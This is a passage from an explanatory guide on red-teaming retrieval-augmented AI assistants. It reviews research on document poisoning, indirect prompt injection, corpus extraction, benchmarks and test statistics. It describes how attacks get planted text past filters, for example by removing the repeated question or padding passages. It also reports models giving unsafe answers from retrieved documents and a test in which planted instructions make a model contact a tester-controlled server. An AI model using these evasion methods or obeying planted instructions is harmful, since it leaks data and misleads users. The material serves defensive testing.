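| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
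| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents did more harm each time, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, safe documents contributed 0.947 × 7.9 = 7.5 of the total 9.2 percentage points, and unsafe ones contributed 0.053 × 31.5 = 1.7.

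In some answers the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added harmful details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly to the task of summarising sources. More documents led to more unsafe answers, which supports this explanation. However, the prompts with retrieval also contained different instructions, which may account for part of the change.

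Gemma-7B's low rate is misleading. It also refused 22.2 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, so it seems to have been safe partly because it was bad at using documents.

A later experiment suggests that the effect of safe documents varies a lot between models. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using a retriever. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random documents. Every model gave harmful answers most often when the documents contained the answer and least often with random documents, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the problem. Documents on the same topic that lacked the answer clearly raised the rate for Qwen-2.5-7B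 and slightly raised it for Phi-4, while the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents.

These five models have 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. The models An and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. The firm therefore has to test the model it uses, with retrieval on.

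An evaluation should also record why the model refuses. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, many refusals with random documents came from a lack of information, not from unwillingness to help. Such a refusal can disappear once someone adds the missing document to the index.

Testing without retrieval can also make a system look worse than it is. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find prompts that broke Llama-3-8B's safety rules without retrieval, and most of these prompts failed once the system added documents. Prompts tuned with documents worked better, but the attack text became part of the search query, so the retriever returned different documents from those used in tuning.

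### A test of the whole system

Xu and colleagues propose a common framework in which testers can insert attacks and defences at each of the six stages from source to response. The example firm can run these tests on a copy of its system that includes marked documents. Each contains an invented fact that nobody could guess and that appears nowhere else, such as an HR note granting a fictitious employee an allowance for keeping bees. If the allowance appears in an answer, even in different words, it came from that note. A random code would be easier to search for, but the model might drop it when paraphrasing.

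1. The testers put a different marked document in each source, and one for each group of readers.
2. They create accounts for an HR officer, a Heron team member, a contractor and an intern, and ask the same questions from each.
3. They plant hostile documents by the routes open to an attacker, such as an email from outside or a file saved by the contractor.
4. They ask the questions again and compare the results with those from the second step.

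The table gives one test for each stage.

| Stage | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Send a document with text that people can't see | The hidden text reaches the index unnoticed |
| Indexing | Withdraw the contractor's access to a marked file | The index still lists him as a reader |
| Retrieval | Ask about the beekeeping allowance as the intern | The HR note is among the results |
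| Prompt assembly | Ask a question as the HR officer, then as the intern | The intern's prompt contains the officer's cached answer |
| Generation | Ask for a supplier's bank details after planting a false account number | The answer gives the false number as fact |
| Response | Plant an instruction to contact a server that the testers control | The server receives a request |

The testers need to see the search results and full prompts as well as the answers. If the HR note enters the intern's prompt, the permission filter has failed even if the model doesn't mention the note, and a differently worded question may lead the model to reveal it.

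Bodea and colleagues count the text users type among the things a RAG system can leak. A test that uses only marked documents would miss this, so one test account should mention an invented fact in a question and another should try to get the system to reveal it.

An early control can also hide weaknesses in later ones. If a mail filter blocks all the planted emails, the firm learns nothing about what the model would have done with them. Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows how it works. Testers can put some hostile documents straight into the index, then run the whole system to see how the controls work together.

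### Useful answers alongside successful attacks

A system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero, so the firm has to count useful answers and refusals in the same test. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured correct answers alongside attack success in a benchmark called RAG Security Bench. The table shows results for the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker has no access to the retriever, tested on 100 target questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4o mini answered from five passages.

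| Defence | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 27% |

The last column covers the answers not counted in the other two, including refusals and other wrong answers. TrustRAG was clearly the best of these defences, but more than a quarter of its answers were still useless to the person asking.

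A defence can make results worse. In the same benchmark, Phantom, an attack meant to cause refusals, never succeeded against the undefended system. With a defence that reworded questions before searching, Phantom's measured success rate rose to 30 per cent. The rewording might have helped the attack or caused refusals by itself. A run with the same defence and no planted documents would distinguish between these explanations.

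### Filters that recognise the test

TrustRAG's result may also depend on the wording of the planted passages. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every passage, and the passages in RAG Security Bench contain it too. Genuine documents rarely repeat a user's exact question, so a filter can do well by detecting the repetition without recognising false claims.

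Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93 per cent of them for their target questions, but the share missed by RAGuard, a filter the researchers rebuilt from its published description, rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent. In another test, they padded planted medical passages with meaningless filler to match the length of genuine ones. TrustRAG's first stage caught every planted passage before the padding and missed 82.7 per cent after it. TrustRAG has further checks, so the complete system may do better.

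The same problem affects RAGOrigin, the system that traces a wrong answer to its source. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 planted texts they checked in its released data. RAGOrigin scores passages partly by their similarity to the question, so its reported accuracy needs to be confirmed on texts that don't repeat the question.

In a survey of 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting in which the defence would run. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a filter caught more planted passages because it was better at recognising them or because it blocked more of everything.

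The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't show how well a filter works at the threshold in use, because it averages over all thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had a high AUC of 0.953 on the padded medical passages, but it missed 98.6 per cent of them at its chosen threshold. A new threshold that allowed 5 per cent false alarms reduced the misses to 32.1 per cent, but the firm would have to discover that the original threshold was wrong before it could correct it.

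Two proposed measures of how a test set was built are meant to show in advance when filters will score too well. They are useful as a warning but can't be used to correct a published result, because they predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose each hostile message has a 1 per cent chance of making the assistant follow its instructions. If the messages succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

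1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366 = 0.63

An attacker who keeps trying has better than even odds of succeeding at least once, even when the success rate per attempt looks negligible in a table. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer than 100 attempts.

The same formula limits what a clean test can prove. Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. With 95 per cent confidence, the highest true rate *p* that fits this result is the one that would produce 300 failures in a row 5 per cent of the time:

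(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, at which the attacker had a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. After *n* attempts without a success, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 attempts without a success.

Repeating an attempt doesn't always add evidence. If the testers sent 30 different messages ten times each, and every message gave the same result each time, they have 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5 per cent. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, so a limit calculated from 3,000 failed attempts to plant false account numbers doesn't cover hidden instructions.

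### What a success rate has to come with

Readers can't interpret an attack's success rate without knowing what the attacker could see and change. Tran and colleagues cite work on membership inference in which attackers did much better when they could see the model's word probabilities as well as its answers. If the firm's interface returns only text, a rate measured with those probabilities overstates the firm's risk from that attack.

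The number of attempts matters just as much. An and colleagues ran each of their prompt-finding methods five times on each of 50 questions. They calculated both the share of each method's 250 attempts that succeeded and the share of questions for which at least one of the five attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the first rate would be 20 per cent and the second 67 per cent, so reporting either without its definition would mislead.

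The report should also state whether the attacker adapted the attack to the defence. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's filter worked got 97.7 per cent of the planted documents past it. To make comparisons fair, Xu and colleagues also ask for the system's configuration, usefulness and delay, and the statistical uncertainty of the results.

### Four benchmarks

A firm can start with the ready-made attacks in public benchmarks, but each benchmark covers only part of the system. BIPIA tests indirect prompt injection. According to Xu and colleagues, it combines five tasks with 250 attacker goals and varies where the hostile instruction appears in the content. It has 626,250 training prompts and 86,250 test prompts, and its developers tested 25 models with it. Xu and colleagues classify it as a test of what happens after retrieval, so it doesn't measure whether a retriever would select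 the hostile text.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from a prompt injection challenge in which participants adapted their attacks to the defences. These attacks make a harder starting point for a test than a set of non-adaptive prompts. But the published attacks are fixed, so testing a new defence requires new attempts against it.

RAG Security Bench tests 13 attacks that use planted documents, and seven defences against them. Some attacks try to make the system give a chosen answer, and others try to make it refuse to answer. The benchmark uses five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each. It also tests conversations with several turns and agents that retrieve records from memory. Attacks worked less well in conversations because the system rewrote each question using the user's earlier messages, so the planted text matched it less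 closely.

KE-Bench tests for leakage. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who asks a series of questions and collects the answers. They score the collected text *A* as

φ(A, D*) − λ × φ(A, D∖D*)

Here D* is the set of documents the attacker wants and D∖D* is the rest of the corpus. The function φ measures how much of a set the answers cover, in wording or meaning, and λ is the penalty for collecting unwanted text. This penalty makes sense for an attacker who wants only one client's notes, but the firm should count every document the user is not allowed to read, whether or not the attacker wanted it.

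The benchmark uses medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. It stores them as whole documents, shorter passages or a graph, and the researchers report that the format affects how much an attacker can extract. Its four defences are a minimum similarity for search results, an instruction not to reveal private text, a summary in place of the original wording, and a model that blocks suspicious questions.

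| Benchmark | Attack | Source of the attempts | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions in outside content | Fixed combinations of tasks, goals and positions | Attack success, usefulness without an attack |
| LLMail-Inject | Prompt injection | An adaptive challenge | Depends on how testers use the dataset |
| RAG Security Bench | Planted documents | 13 published attacks | Correct answers, attack success, retrieval of planted text |
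| KE-Bench | Questions that extract the corpus | Repeated questions that can build on earlier answers | Coverage of the private documents |

Of the 135 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 15 mainly concern evaluation, and only KE-Bench among them centres on unknown future questions or records. Nearly half of the attack papers study attacks of this broader kind. These counts are a rough guide to the field, because the reviewers chose most of the 135 studies from 552 eligible works.

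Tests with questions fixed in advance could miss a campaign to slant the assistant's advice on pumps. The firm can reduce this risk by having one group plant the documents while another, which hasn't seen them, writes the questions.

### Why published rates can't be ranked

The same attack can have very different success rates in two tests. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 97 per cent for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, but Zhang and colleagues measured 62 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the language model, because the original test used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available. They then added more passages with correct answers to the corpus and repeated the attacks.

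| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, attacker has the retriever's parameters | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, variant AS | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, variant AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |

The two variants of CorruptRAG look equally dangerous on the original corpus, but one is far more successful on the larger corpora. Prompt injection ranks first on the original corpus and a distant second on the larger ones. A firm that defends against the attack with the highest published success rate could therefore be prioritizing the wrong attack for its own documents.

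Attack success rates also depend on which steps the benchmark includes. A benchmark that puts a planted email straight into the prompt measures only whether the model follows the email's instructions. One that includes the search reports a lower rate for the same attack on the same assistant, because the attack also fails whenever the retriever doesn't select the email.

Measures of leakage are even harder to compare. One study may count passages copied word for word, another may count personal details revealed, and a third may measure the accuracy of membership inference. If the maintenance assistant reveals in its own words that a named client had a burst pipe, a count of copied passages would not include that leak. Bodea and colleagues also found that few papers specify which form of leakage they aim to prevent.

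The choice of judge can also change the result. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three models to label answers as safe or unsafe. On questions about fraud, two of them flagged 14.8 and 16.2 per cent of the answers, while the third flagged 0.2 per cent. Across all subjects, agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Testers can avoid this problem for marked facts and outgoing requests, which ordinary software or a person can check directly.

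Comparisons between models are more reliable when one team runs them under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. All were substantially vulnerable to planted text, but Claude resisted it much better than the others, especially when the attacker was trying to force a particular answer. Newer models have replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

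The system card for a current model, which is the developer's safety report, may give an injection rate. Before using that rate, the firm should check which tools the model had, how many attempts the attacker made and whether the developer's other safeguards were on, since any of these can make rates from different developers differ. To choose between two models, the firm can run both on the copy of its own system, with the same planted documents, accounts and questions.
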